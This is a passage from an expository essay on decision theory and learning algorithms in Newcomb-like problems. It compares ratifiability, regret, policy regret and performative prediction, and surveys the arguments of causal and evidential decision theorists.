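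This outcome depends on how the learner starts. If it initially prefers a2, it receives rewards of about 0.2575 for a2 and 0.255 for a1, so it may never switch to a1.

Bell and colleagues prove that if exploration dies out and a learner of this type takes several actions in shares of rounds that converge to positive values, then those actions must give the same reward when taken every time. Always taking a1 gives a reward of 0.75 and always taking a2 gives 0.25, so one of the two must have a share of zero. Their theorems allow it to be a2. A learner can keep trying an action that looks better each time, yet take it in a vanishing share of rounds, if the action gives less reward once the learner takes it all the time.

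Softmax learners can mix actions, but they don't always find a ratifiable mixture when one exists. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show this. It has three actions arranged in a circle, and the reward for each action is the probability of the next one. If all three probabilities are above 1/4, each action also gets a bonus proportional to its own probability, and this bonus is largest near the even mixture.

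The only ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time. But if the probabilities are slightly uneven, at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the formula gives payoffs of about 1.62, 1.29 and 1.39. The most likely action pays the most, so the learner takes it even more often. Once the probabilities are far enough from equal, the bonus disappears. At 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the third action pays 0.6 and the others 0.2, so the learner starts to favour the third action, then the second, then the first, and the cycle repeats.

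Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner whose temperature goes to zero almost surely doesn't converge here if it keeps exploring and updates all its estimates at the same rate. The policy can approach the even mixture only if the differences between the estimates vanish, but near the mixture small differences tend to grow. This failure loses a lot of reward, because the even mixture is also the best policy, with an expected reward of about 2.03, and no policy earns more than 1/3 without the bonus.

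### What the simulations found

Bell and colleagues also ran simulations, beginning with an altered Death in Damascus in which fleeing to Aleppo still gives a reward of 5 if Death is there too. The only ratifiable policy is to flee with probability 2/3, which is also the best policy, with an average reward of 6.67. They chose this version because an even split could simply mean that the learner's temperature was still too high for it to favour either action.

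The softmax learners had a temperature of n^(−α) in round n, so a larger α meant faster cooling. A run counted as a success if the learner valued fleeing at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. Always fleeing gives a reward of 5, so a learner stuck in Aleppo would fall short. The experiment had 20,000 runs for each value of α in steps of 0.025, and 510,000 for each step of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, where the success rate had a kink that reappeared whenever the experiment was repeated. The learners converged reliably when cooling was slow enough. A single run with α = 0.3 shows the probabilities approaching the mixture.

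The second test was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who draws from the learner's own policy, with rewards of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Bell and colleagues ran five softmax learners with a temperature of 1/log t in round t, and five ε-greedy learners with ε = 0.01. All ten estimated each move's value as its average past reward. The softmax policies showed no sign of converging. For the ε-greedy learners, even the share of all rounds so far in which they had played rock kept rising and falling, in longer and longer cycles. After a learner has mostly played rock, its estimate for paper becomes the highest and it switches to paper, and after enough rounds of paper it switches to scissors. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner converges in this game.

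Failing to converge to the ratifiable policy increases the learner's reward in this game. Both players follow the same policy, so wins and losses are equally likely, and a win and a loss add up to −9. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time. This produces the fewest draws, so it has the lowest expected reward of any policy, −3. Always playing rock produces only draws and earns 0. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 always has a favourite move, so it draws in about 98% of rounds and loses only about 0.09 per round on average. It would lose over thirty times as much if it converged to the ratifiable policy.

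The evidence is limited to small problems and simple learners. Bell and colleagues found that learning converged slowly given how simple the problems were, and they did not study algorithms that adjust the policy directly or build a model of their environment.

### Repeating what has worked

The *law of effect*, a much older idea from psychology, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response that has been followed by satisfaction. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, applies this idea to Newcomb-like problems by having an agent choose whatever action has been followed by high rewards in similar problems. He shows that this procedure results in evidential decision theory, which recommends taking one box. He calls the proof trivial but notes that people often find the result surprising.

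In the simplest case, the predictor foresees the action itself. The average reward that has followed each action then estimates the expected reward *given* that action, which is what evidential decision theory maximises.

When the predictor responds to the policy, the result depends on which rounds the learner compares. Suppose a learner follows each of three policies for 1,000 rounds in the problem from the appendix.

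| Policy | Average after a1 | Average after a2 | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| p = 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| p = 1 | 0.75 | – | 0.75 |
| All 3,000 rounds | 0.667 | 0.375 | 0.521 |

Action a2 does better than a1 under the only policy that takes both actions, but a1 does better over all 3,000 rounds because the learner took it mostly when the predictor expected it. p = 1 does best in the final column, which compares whole policies.

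Exp3 in effect makes the comparison in the middle row, since it estimates the reward that each action would have given in each round. A learner whose policy converges eventually makes the same comparison, because its estimates come to reflect a single policy. The ε-greedy learner that kept returning to a1 relied on averages from different policies, as in the bottom row. Bell and colleagues explain that in most earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems, learners assign values directly to policies, or to whatever the agent chooses. Such learners converge to the option with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. The learners that Bell and colleagues study also follow policies but assign values to actions.

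Oesterheld and colleagues show that crediting the policy can also go wrong if the agent tests its policies on different problems. In their example, the agent sees a set of numbers between 0 and 1 and receives whichever it picks. One policy always picks the largest. Another picks the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. The first policy is never worse, but if the agent tries it mainly when all the numbers are small, it will have a worse record than the second.

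A common solution is to decide at random which policy to test in each round, as in a randomised trial. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this removes the bias if the randomness is independent of the problem. In a Newcomb-like problem, however, it also brings back the original comparison. If the learner tosses a coin in every round between "always a1" and "always a2", the predictor's copy does too, so the predictor responds to p = 1/2. "Always a1" then appears to earn 0.5 and "always a2" 0.625. The test of the self-driving car that chose its driving style each morning had the same flaw. The learner can find out that always choosing a1 earns 0.75 only if it keeps to that policy long enough for the predictor's copy to adopt it too.

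The learner also needs the right policies on its list. In the problem with a penalty for being predictable, a list of p = 0, 1/2 and 1 is good enough. The learner would settle on 1/2 and get a reward of 0.50, compared with 0.5025 for the best policy and −24 for the ratifiable one. If the list contained only p = 0 and p = 1, the learner would settle on the ratifiable policy.

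## Is it irrational to accept the lower reward?

A causal decision theorist can accept every calculation so far and still deny that an agent who always chooses a2 has made a mistake. That agent earns 0.25 in the appendix's problem, and it could have earned 0.75 only if the predictor had made a different prediction. By the time the agent acts, the prediction has already been made. On this view, the agent did as well as anyone could have done in the same poor position.

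### The argument from a settled prediction

When the agent comes to choose, the predictor's copy has already chosen either a1 or a2. The payoffs are then as follows.

| | The copy chose a1 | The copy chose a2 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes a1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| The agent takes a2 | 1 | 1/4 |

If the copy chose a1, the agent gains 1/4 by taking a2. If the copy chose a2, both actions give the same reward. The agent can't change what the copy chose, so a2 is never worse and may be better. With the fixed bonus of 0.01 that removed the tie in the discussion of ratifiability, a2 gives a strictly higher reward whatever the copy chose, just as taking both boxes does in Newcomb's problem.

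The argument works only if the agent has no influence over the column. *Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, shows why with the example of an extortionist who threatens to smash a driver's windscreen unless she pays him $10. Whether or not the windscreen ends up broken, she has $10 more if she hasn't paid. But she should still pay, because paying keeps the windscreen intact and a new one costs $1,000. Two-boxers therefore rely on a narrower principle, *causal dominance*, which rules out an action if some other action gives a higher reward in every state, where the states are ones you know you can't affect.

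Another argument for the same conclusion appeals to what the agent would do with more information. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes one that he compares to an argument of Nozick's. If you knew what was in the opaque box, you would take both boxes, whatever it contained. It seems sensible to defer to a better-informed version of yourself, so you should take both now. Schwarz imagines a friend who has looked inside the box. She would advise you to take both whatever she had seen, and since you already know this, you don't need an actual friend to tell you.

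### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" David Lewis, a philosopher and two-boxer, replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that there was no million for two-boxers to take when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He was following Gibbard and Harper, who had concluded that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, since their choice doesn't cause the reward. Joyce defended the same reply in 1999. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) summarise it in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*: taking as fixed whether the money is in the box, causal decision theory makes the best of the situation and evidential decision theory does not.

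Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, develops the reply with a case in which an observer looks at each player and, without predicting their choice, puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that the player has blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed players tend to take one box and the others tend to take both. The one-boxers will be far richer, but they are rich because of their eyes, and each of them gave up $1,000 by taking only one box. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is the same in this respect. If the predictor works from a brain scan, he rewards people who have a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have.

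Earnings can still be good evidence of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities. In Wells's example, a box contains either a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, depending on a fair coin, and players may take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, while those who pay lose $2,000, and the difference is due only to their choices. In the appendix's problem, by contrast, the opportunities differ. An agent with p = 1 chooses between options worth 3/4 and 1, while an agent with p = 0 has two options worth 1/4 each.

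An evidentialist can reply that eye colour is a poor comparison. A player who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about the opaque box from her decision, so evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes in that case, as Wells points out. In Newcomb's problem, people get the opportunity because they are one-boxers. *Newcomb University* quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, as holding that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us. The reply is even stronger when the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program, because the "property" he rewards is then the agent's own probability of choosing a1. It is odd to treat that probability as a matter of luck, like having blue eyes.

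Lewis did not think that either the taunt or his answer to it could settle anything. He asked whether both sides had to accept the moral about rewarded irrationality, and tried to construct the mirror image of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million in the box for anyone he expects to make the choice that *evidential* decision theory calls irrational. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so evidential decision theory calls it rational. The same happens if the choice is taking both. Such a predictor is therefore impossible, and an evidentialist can never expect, while choosing, to be poorer for having chosen rationally. Lewis called the dispute a standoff because two-boxers can consistently say that the one-boxers' wealth proves nothing, while one-boxers can consistently say that it proves a lot.

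Evidentialists can also do badly when we compare what whole policies earn. In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe tells a one-boxer called Erica that it isn't fair to compare their winnings, because "you had more money in front of you". When that fails to persuade Erica, Chloe reminds her of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes in a transparent version, because a player who can see the contents learns nothing more about them from her choice. But the players who usually find a million are those who would take only one box even after seeing it. Wells adds that if the boxes were open by default and the predictor were 90% reliable, an evidentialist would pay up to $799,000 *not* to look, because looking would lead her to take both.

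Wells then combines this reluctance to look with the coin that decided between the cheque and the bill. A predictor foresees whether the player will pay $3,000 for the box, and sets a light:

- If the box holds the cheque and he foresees that she will take it for nothing, the light is on.
- If the box holds the bill and he foresees that she will pay, the light is off.
- In the other two cases he tosses a coin to decide.

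She can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor never makes mistakes, the expected results given each choice are as follows.

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for nothing | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

An evidentialist who looks will pay for the box either way and lose $2,000 on average. Foreseeing this, she pays $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000. A causal theorist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Both face the same fair coin, so the evidentialist can't blame her loss on worse opportunities.

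The causal theorist's policy also has the highest expected reward here, because what is in the box doesn't depend on the player's policy. Ranking policies by expected reward therefore agrees with causal decision theory in this case and with evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem, so using this ranking doesn't commit us to evidential decision theory.

### The action, the policy and the learner

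Much of this dispute concerns only one of three questions that are easy to run together:

- Which action should an agent take once the prediction is fixed?
- Which policy should it adopt, if it can adopt one before the prediction?
- By what standard should we judge a learning algorithm?

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about the action but agree about the policy. Suppose that a causal decision theorist can set p before the predictor makes his copy, and must then act on it. Her setting now has a causal effect on the payoffs, because the copy will have the same p. She therefore values each setting at its expected reward, which is highest at p = 1. If she expects to choose a2 when left to herself, she should be willing to give up as much as 1/2 in reward to bind herself to a1. In the dollar version of Newcomb's problem, she should be willing to pay up to $999,000.

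Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the same pattern. Before the predictor examines the agent, causal decision theory recommends committing to one box, and even paying to do so, but afterwards it recommends taking two. Schwarz, a causal theorist, calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one box before the prediction should do so. The commitment must turn the agent's future self into an automaton that will carry out the plan. An intention isn't enough, because an agent who remains free to choose will take a2, and so will its copy.

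Schwarz noticed that many of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class were thinking about commitment. They argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there, and many agreed that the argument applied equally to the transparent version, where evidential decision theory recommends taking both. Their reasoning is a good answer to the question about policies but less clearly answers the one about actions.

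Choosing a standard for a learner is more like choosing a policy than an action. A programmer decides how an algorithm's probabilities will respond to experience before any predictor has copied it. If she expects it to face the appendix's problem many times, she can compare algorithms by the reward they would get, and one with vanishing regret will get close to 0.25 per round. A causal decision theorist therefore has a reason, on her own theory, not to demand vanishing regret here. That reason disappears if the predictor made all his predictions earlier, from some previous program, because the new algorithm's p would then have no effect on the payoffs and low regret would again go with high reward.

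Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer were arguing about learners, and they conceded that the rational choice in Newcomb's problem itself is disputed. A two-boxer can therefore accept their argument and still hold that taking both boxes is rational. The extension to ratifiability has less force against Jeffrey, who proposed ratificationism as a rule for choosing after the prediction has been made and wanted it to recommend both boxes. Telling him that the ratifiable choice earns less only repeats the taunt. It is a real objection to using ratifiability to select a policy in advance or to judge whether a learner has learned well.

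### Choosing what you will regret

A two-boxer may hope to settle the dispute with a principle about regret, since a one-boxer knows in advance that she will wish she had taken the other $1,000 as well. Frank Arntzenius (2008) proposed such a principle and called it Piaf's maxim, after Edith Piaf. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer, 2015) gives the maxim as the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions.

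Under Pruss's similar principle, a decision is irrational if merely learning of it makes it rational to regret it. Pruss also gives a case that is a problem for both principles. You may take one of two opaque boxes. A predictor has put $1,000 in the one he thought you wouldn't take, and he is right slightly more often than not, say 60% of the time. Whichever box you settle on, it has a 40% chance of holding the money and the other has a 60% chance, so you will at once wish you had decided differently. The case is realistic, since a friend could probably guess that well. Either both choices are irrational or the principle is false. Pruss isn't sure, but leans towards thinking it is false.

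He suggests a weaker replacement, that if you made a decision *rationally*, learning that you made it can't rationally require you to regret it. To make this consistent with the case of the two opaque boxes, he classes each choice there as neither rational nor irrational. In Newcomb's problem, the replacement implies that taking one box isn't rational, but no longer that it is irrational, so it doesn't give an argument for taking both.

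In a 2009 talk, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce distinguishes a strong "no regrets" principle, which forbids any choice you know you will regret, from a weak one, which forbids such a choice only if there is an alternative you would not regret. The weak principle permits either of Pruss's boxes and still rules out taking one box in Newcomb's problem. But in the case of the cigars and cigarettes, it leaves the man with 1 when he could have had 6, just as ratifiability does.

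Joyce's own theory permits some choices that the agent knows she will regret. He works through one of Egan's cases, in which you have a gun aimed at a king. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. Among people like you, 30% have a brain lesion that would make them miss. The lesion also makes people bolder, so 70% of those who have it shoot, compared with 10% of those who don't. Based on the 30% figure alone, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But three-quarters of the people who shoot have the lesion, so once you have decided to shoot, you should value shooting at −5. Only an eighth of those who refrain have it, so once you have decided to refrain, you should value shooting at 7.5.

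Egan took causal decision theory to recommend shooting, and thought this clearly wrong. Joyce replies that you use the theory to evaluate your options given your present beliefs, and shouldn't act on the evaluation until it takes account of everything relevant, including your own inclination. As you lean towards shooting, you become more confident that you have the lesion, and shooting looks worse. You settle when the probability of the lesion is 1/2 and both options are worth 0, and you may then rationally do either. Whichever you choose will give you evidence about the lesion that makes you wish you had chosen the other, and you can foresee this. Plommer tentatively accepts the version of this view that Joyce published in 2012.

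Arntzenius tried to keep his maxim by letting the agent decide on probabilities instead of a single act, so that she could choose a mixture she did not want to change. Plommer objects that in many of these cases the mixture seems free of regret only because its value is calculated incorrectly. In his example, an animal shelter tosses a coin and sends you either two cats or two dogs, named Tom and Tim. Betting $100 that Tim is a cat is a fair bet, and so is betting that he is a dog. But suppose you must bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. Averaging the two fair bets gives a value of zero, although you are certain to lose $100, because Tom and Tim are always the same species. The formula for V(p) also averages the payoffs of a1 and a2, and it would be wrong for the same reason if a single inner tendency determined both the agent's draw and the copy's.

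Using a regret principle to support a2 faces a further difficulty, because the principle also applies to the decision about which policy to adopt. An agent that sets p = 0 before the prediction will regret it once it learns what it has done, since p = 1 would have earned three times as much. It would not regret setting p = 1, because no other setting earns more. The same principle therefore favours a2 after the prediction but a1 before it.

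### Two boxes without the dominance principle

Some philosophers who would take both boxes reject the usual argument for doing so. Spencer and Wells argue that causal dominance is false, using a predictor they call the Semi-Frustrater. You press either a white button or a black one, each connected to a box, and get what is in that box. One box contains $100 and the other nothing, and the predictor has put the money in the box he thought you would not pick. You may press with either hand, and using the right hand earns an extra $5. The predictor scanned only half of your brain. He is right 90% of the time about people who press with the right hand and 50% of the time about people who press with the left.

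Pressing either button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing the same button with the left, wherever the money is. Causal dominance therefore forbids using the left hand. But people who use their right hand average $15 and those who use their left average $50, and Spencer and Wells think a rational agent must use her left hand.

A causal theorist can't answer this by saying that left-handers had better opportunities, because every player chooses in a room that contains exactly $105. Spencer and Wells conclude that the right-handers are poorer because they choose badly. They do accept that reply to the taunt in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers almost always choose in a room with over a million dollars and two-boxers almost always choose in a room with $1,000.

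Their own argument for taking both boxes is that you are rationally required to choose an option if you are in a position to know that it will pay more than any other, and would still be in a position to know this given that you had chosen it. Someone facing Newcomb's problem meets this condition. She doesn't know what two-boxing will pay, but she knows that it pays more than one-boxing, and deciding to two-box doesn't change that. Someone facing the Semi-Frustrater doesn't meet it, because as soon as she settles on a right-handed press of one button, she expects the other button to pay more. The argument covers the appendix's problem if a2 has its fixed bonus of 0.01. Without the bonus, a2 pays no more than a1 when the copy chose a2, so the agent can't know that a2 pays more.

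Spencer and Wells think that a one-boxer who resists the argument has to deny that the best option, given all the facts, is the one that would actually pay the most. Ahmed suggested to them a measure that uses only facts that the agent's choice gives no evidence about. They test it on a case in which an envelope contains $40 and two boxes contain $100 between them. A predictor has put all $100 in one box if he thought you would take the other, or $50 in each if he thought you would take the envelope. Suppose that box A holds the $100. There seems to be a sense in which you ought to take box A, even if you had no way of knowing that the money was there. But Ahmed's measure ranks the envelope first, because your choice is evidence about where the money is. A one-boxer who wants only practical guidance may not mind this result, since Spencer and Wells agree that taking the envelope is the rational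 choice in this case.

Their defence of a2 doesn't support requiring ratifiability. They say that being ratifiable doesn't make an option more worth choosing, and they reject Egan's lexical version because of Skyrms's three-shell case, in which the only ratifiable option pays $1 and the other two pay $9 each. In their view, the reason to choose a2 is that the agent knows it pays more. Stability matters only because knowledge that disappears when the agent chooses can't guide the choice.

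### Ignoring how good the situation is

The regret calculation cancelled the part of the reward that both actions share, which was nearly all the agent stood to gain. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood defends a theory that cancels it on purpose. He takes his cue from Tolkien's wizard, who tells Frodo that we can't decide what times we live in, only what to do with the time we have. Wedgwood argues that if you can't affect which state of the world you are in, your decision should depend only on how your options compare *within* each state, even though some states are better to be in than others.

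With two options, his theory scores each option in each state by how far its payoff lies above or below the midpoint of the two payoffs. It then averages each option's scores, weighting each state by its probability given that you choose that option. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores +$500 and one-boxing −$500 in either state, so the theory selects two-boxing. In the appendix's problem, if the agent must choose one action for certain, a1 scores −1/8 and a2 scores 0, so the theory selects a2, which yields a reward of 1/4.

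Wedgwood gives a starker example of his own. A predictor has filled two boxes, and you must take exactly one.

| | Predicted: Left | Predicted: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $100 | $1,000 |
| Take Right | $120 | $500 |

You are practically certain that he is right, so you expect $100 from taking Left and $500 from taking Right. Wedgwood's theory recommends Left, which scores −$10, while Right scores −$250. Wedgwood finds this acceptable because he thinks taking Right would be an attempt to give yourself good news about a situation you can't change, though he reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagreed. Minimising regret also recommends Left, because Left falls only $20 short of the better box and Right falls $500 short.

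Wedgwood nevertheless rejects the rule of minimising regret, because it doesn't favour an option for being much better than its rival. Suppose that if you choose A, A will pay 10 and B would have paid 9, and that if you choose B, B will pay 10 and A would have paid 0. Both choices have zero regret. Wedgwood thinks there is an obvious reason to prefer B, and his midpoint rule favours it, with a score of +5 for B and +1/2 for A. You would receive 10 either way, so someone concerned only with reward would be indifferent between them.

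The theory's recommendation can change when there are more than two options. You could always do something dreadful, such as giving all your money to the politician you most despise. If options like this count towards the average in each state, they lower it so much that both boxes score well above it, and the theory switches from Left to Right. When the benchmark is equally low in every state, comparing an option with it is much the same as comparing payoffs across states. Wedgwood regards the switch as a defect. He considers excluding options that you are virtually certain never to choose and options that another option dominates, but leaves open which repair is best.

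His argument for ignoring the level of the payoffs is strongest after the prediction, and it doesn't apply to an agent who chooses her policy beforehand. He defines states as things the agent can't control, but before the prediction is made, the predictor's opinion is still within her control. If she could commit to Right at that point, she would be choosing between $500 and $100, with no state to hold fixed.

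### Paying for a box that is probably empty

In every case where causal decision theory earns less than it might have, one can reply that the agent never had the chance to earn more. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case in which a causal decision theorist could walk away without loss but voluntarily loses money instead. They found one in the adversarial offer described earlier, where two boxes are priced at $1 each, and each holds $3 if the seller predicted that the buyer wouldn't buy it. Buyer and seller both believe the seller's predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no way to randomise that the seller can't foresee.

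A buyer who pays $1 for a box has a 25% chance of finding $3 in it, so he loses $0.25 on average. A causal theorist calculates differently. Let q0 be his probability that the seller predicted he would decline, and q1 and q2 his probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted he would buy it, so its chance of being full is q0 + q2, and for box 2 it is q0 + q1. The sum of these chances is 2q0 + q1 + q2, which is at least 1. He therefore thinks at least one box has a 50% or higher chance of being full, which makes it worth at least $1.50 to him. He buys that box for $1, expecting a profit of at least $0.50. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

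The loss becomes certain if the seller also makes an offer the day before. Suppose she made her prediction on Sunday, the boxes go on sale on Tuesday, and on Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average if the sale goes ahead, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing on both days. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*, and similar constructions are among the best-known arguments for maximising expected utility.

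Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the replies open to a causal theorist, including that nobody could predict him well enough. But the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects a profit of at least $0.05 from one of them, and the seller still makes about $0.05 on average. People are predictable even when it costs them money. In rock-paper-scissors, which has a similar structure, most follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. A deterministic program is completely predictable to a seller who has read its code.

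The buyer could toss a coin if he had one. But causal decision theory never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the box that looks best, so some causal theorists won't toss it. The seller can deter the rest by watching for the coin and emptying both boxes if she sees it. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so they too would choose without it.

A causal theorist might instead say that the theory wasn't meant for such cases, as a car isn't meant to run under water. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this reply unattractive because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists use to recommend their theory.

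A better defence is that causal decision theory often has good reason to give different advice at different times. It recommends committing to take one box before Newcomb's prediction and taking two after it, because the prediction ends the agent's influence over the opaque box. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that no such event happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer's view of Tuesday's purchase changes only because he treats it as a fact about the future on Monday and as a choice on Tuesday.

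Some causal theorists may prefer to amend the theory. Requiring ratifiability doesn't help a buyer who can't randomise, because none of his options is ratifiable, including declining. He could follow whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday. That would stop him from paying the $0.20, but it makes no difference when Tuesday's sale is the only decision. If he may also follow a plan he would have made before the prediction, he will take one box in Newcomb's problem, provided that he had some earlier choice to make. Even a choice about whether to eat a peppermint would be enough, and a causal theorist may not want his answer to depend on something so trivial. Another amendment gives the buyer several sets of probabilities and has him judge each option by the least favourable set. He then declines the offer, since each box is probably empty on at least one set, and he still takes both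 boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is better on every set.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". Because of it, causal theorists can't claim that their theory always makes the best of a bad situation. The buyer could always have declined, and one of the boxes contains $3 whenever the seller expects a purchase.

However, it is aimed at causal decision theory, not at minimising regret. If the seller is never wrong, buying a box loses $1 when the other would have made $2, a regret of $3, while declining has a regret of $2. A buyer who had to pick one option and wanted the least regret would therefore decline. The offer also doesn't prove that a1 is the right action in the appendix's problem. A causal theorist who judges options by the least favourable probabilities can refuse the seller and still take a2. Spencer and Wells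 can too, because their argument for two boxes doesn't apply when settling on an option makes another look better. Whether a2 is the rational action once the prediction is fixed is still disputed, but neither side has a reason to set p = 0 beforehand.

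## Can a better criterion be found?

Minimising regret can lower reward because its benchmark pairs an action with a prediction that nobody would have made about an agent disposed to take that action. One repair keeps regret but compares the agent's reward with what another policy would actually have received. Another ignores the rewards of untaken actions and judges an agent by the rewards it receives. Both lead a learner to a1 in the appendix's problem, but only under certain conditions.

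### Comparing the agent with other policies

Arora and colleagues proposed the first repair and called it *policy regret*. It is the reward that the best policy in some comparison class would have collected, with the environment responding to that policy throughout, minus the reward that the agent did collect. If the environment doesn't respond to the agent, this equals ordinary regret. In the appendix's problem the best policy earns 3/4, so

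Policy regret = 3/4 − V(p) = 1/2 − 3p/4 + p²/4

| p | V(p), expected reward | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

Minimising policy regret means maximising V(p), as it did under the earlier definition of regret as a shortfall from the optimal policy. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* asks whether an algorithm with no policy regret must also have no regret in the usual sense. Here it can't, because the only policy with no policy regret has the most regret in the usual sense.

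A comparison class for Newcomb-like problems has to include mixed policies. Arora and colleagues mostly compare the player with someone who takes the same action in every round. This is enough in the appendix's problem, where always taking a1 is best. In Death in Damascus, however, always staying and always fleeing both earn 0, so an agent that always stays has no policy regret relative to these two policies, although tossing a coin would earn it 5.

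For an agent that already knows the formula for V(p), policy regret adds nothing to the instruction to maximise reward. It is more useful for measuring how much reward a learner loses while it is still finding out which policy is best.

### What a learner can find out

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every environment. Their proof uses the environment described earlier, in which the first action fixes the loss in all later rounds. With two actions, any algorithm starts with one of them at least half the time. If that action is the wrong one, the algorithm's expected loss is at least 1/2 in every later round, whereas always taking the other action would lose nothing. The algorithm can't correct the mistake because it sees no informative loss until after its first action.

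The prospects are better if the environment has a short memory, meaning that its response depends only on the present action and the m actions before it. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary algorithm, such as Exp3, and make it repeat each action it draws for a whole batch of rounds. It then receives the batch's average result as if it had played a single round. The previous batch's action still affects the first m rounds, but after that the environment responds as it would to an agent that always takes the current action.

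With two actions, this version of Exp3 has a total policy regret of at most about 2.1 × (m + 1) × T^(2/3) over T rounds, plus smaller terms. For a million rounds and m = 1, the batches last about 47 rounds and the average policy regret is at most about 0.043. Exp3's bound on average ordinary regret is about 0.003 for the same number of rounds, so learning about policies is slower. In 2012, Arora and colleagues didn't know whether a faster rate was possible or whether the batches were necessary.

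We can see the difference batches make by replacing the predictor in the appendix's problem with one who expects the agent to repeat its last action. After a1, taking a1 again gives a reward of 3/4 and taking a2 gives 1. After a2, both actions give 1/4. Without batches, Exp3 compares the actions within each round, where a2 is always at least as good, so it drifts towards a2 and a reward of 1/4. With batches of 47 rounds, a batch of a1 averages at least 0.739 and a batch of a2 at most 0.266, so Exp3 moves to a1.

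Their theorem doesn't cover a predictor who responds to the present policy, but batches also work against one who copies the program along with its memory. After the first round of a batch, both the program and its copy have fixed their action. Two-round batches are long enough. If the program draws a1 with probability p at the start of a batch, a batch of a1 averages 1/2 + p/4, which is larger for every p than the 1/4 + 3p/8 that a batch of a2 averages.

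The same device would be disastrous in Death in Damascus, because Death would know the agent's city for the rest of each batch. In this problem, the learner also needs the option of tossing a coin every round for a whole batch.

An example from Arora and colleagues shows why a learner can't work out these comparisons from rewards alone. An adversary feeds the player's history into a simulation of Exp3 and sets each action's loss to the probability that Exp3 would take it. If the player is Exp3 and has two actions, its probabilities approach 1/2 and it loses 1/2 per round. A player who always took the same action would lose almost nothing per round in the long run, because the simulated Exp3 would learn to avoid that action.

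Now suppose that the adversary uses the player's own probabilities instead of a simulation of Exp3. A player who always took the same action would then lose 1 in every round, and an even split would be the best policy. Exp3 faces the same losses in both cases, yet its policy regret approaches 1/2 per round in the first case and zero in the second. To distinguish the two cases, Exp3 would have to try another policy or know something about how the adversary works.

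### Models that change their own data

Developers of predictive models face the same difficulty when deploying a model changes the data. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, while an optimal model has the lowest loss once deployed. *Performative Prediction*, the 2020 paper that introduced this distinction, illustrates it with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast.

In one version of this example, a feature x is +1 or −1. The model's forecast for heads is 1/2 + θx, and the true probability of heads is 1/2 + 0.2x + 0.2θx. The stable model has θ = 0.25. When x = +1, it forecasts a 75% chance of heads, which is exactly right. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. For the same x, it forecasts 83% when the true chance is 77%, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and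 so easier to predict. A developer who wanted accurate probabilities might therefore prefer the stable model, even though the other model is optimal by the chosen measure of reward.

Low-regret algorithms lead to stability here too. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) consider a developer who deploys a series of models chosen by a low-regret algorithm, and then picks one at random for each use. They prove that this mixture is stable to within the algorithm's average regret, however the data respond to the models. They value stability because it ends the cycle in which each new model changes the data and so makes another model necessary.

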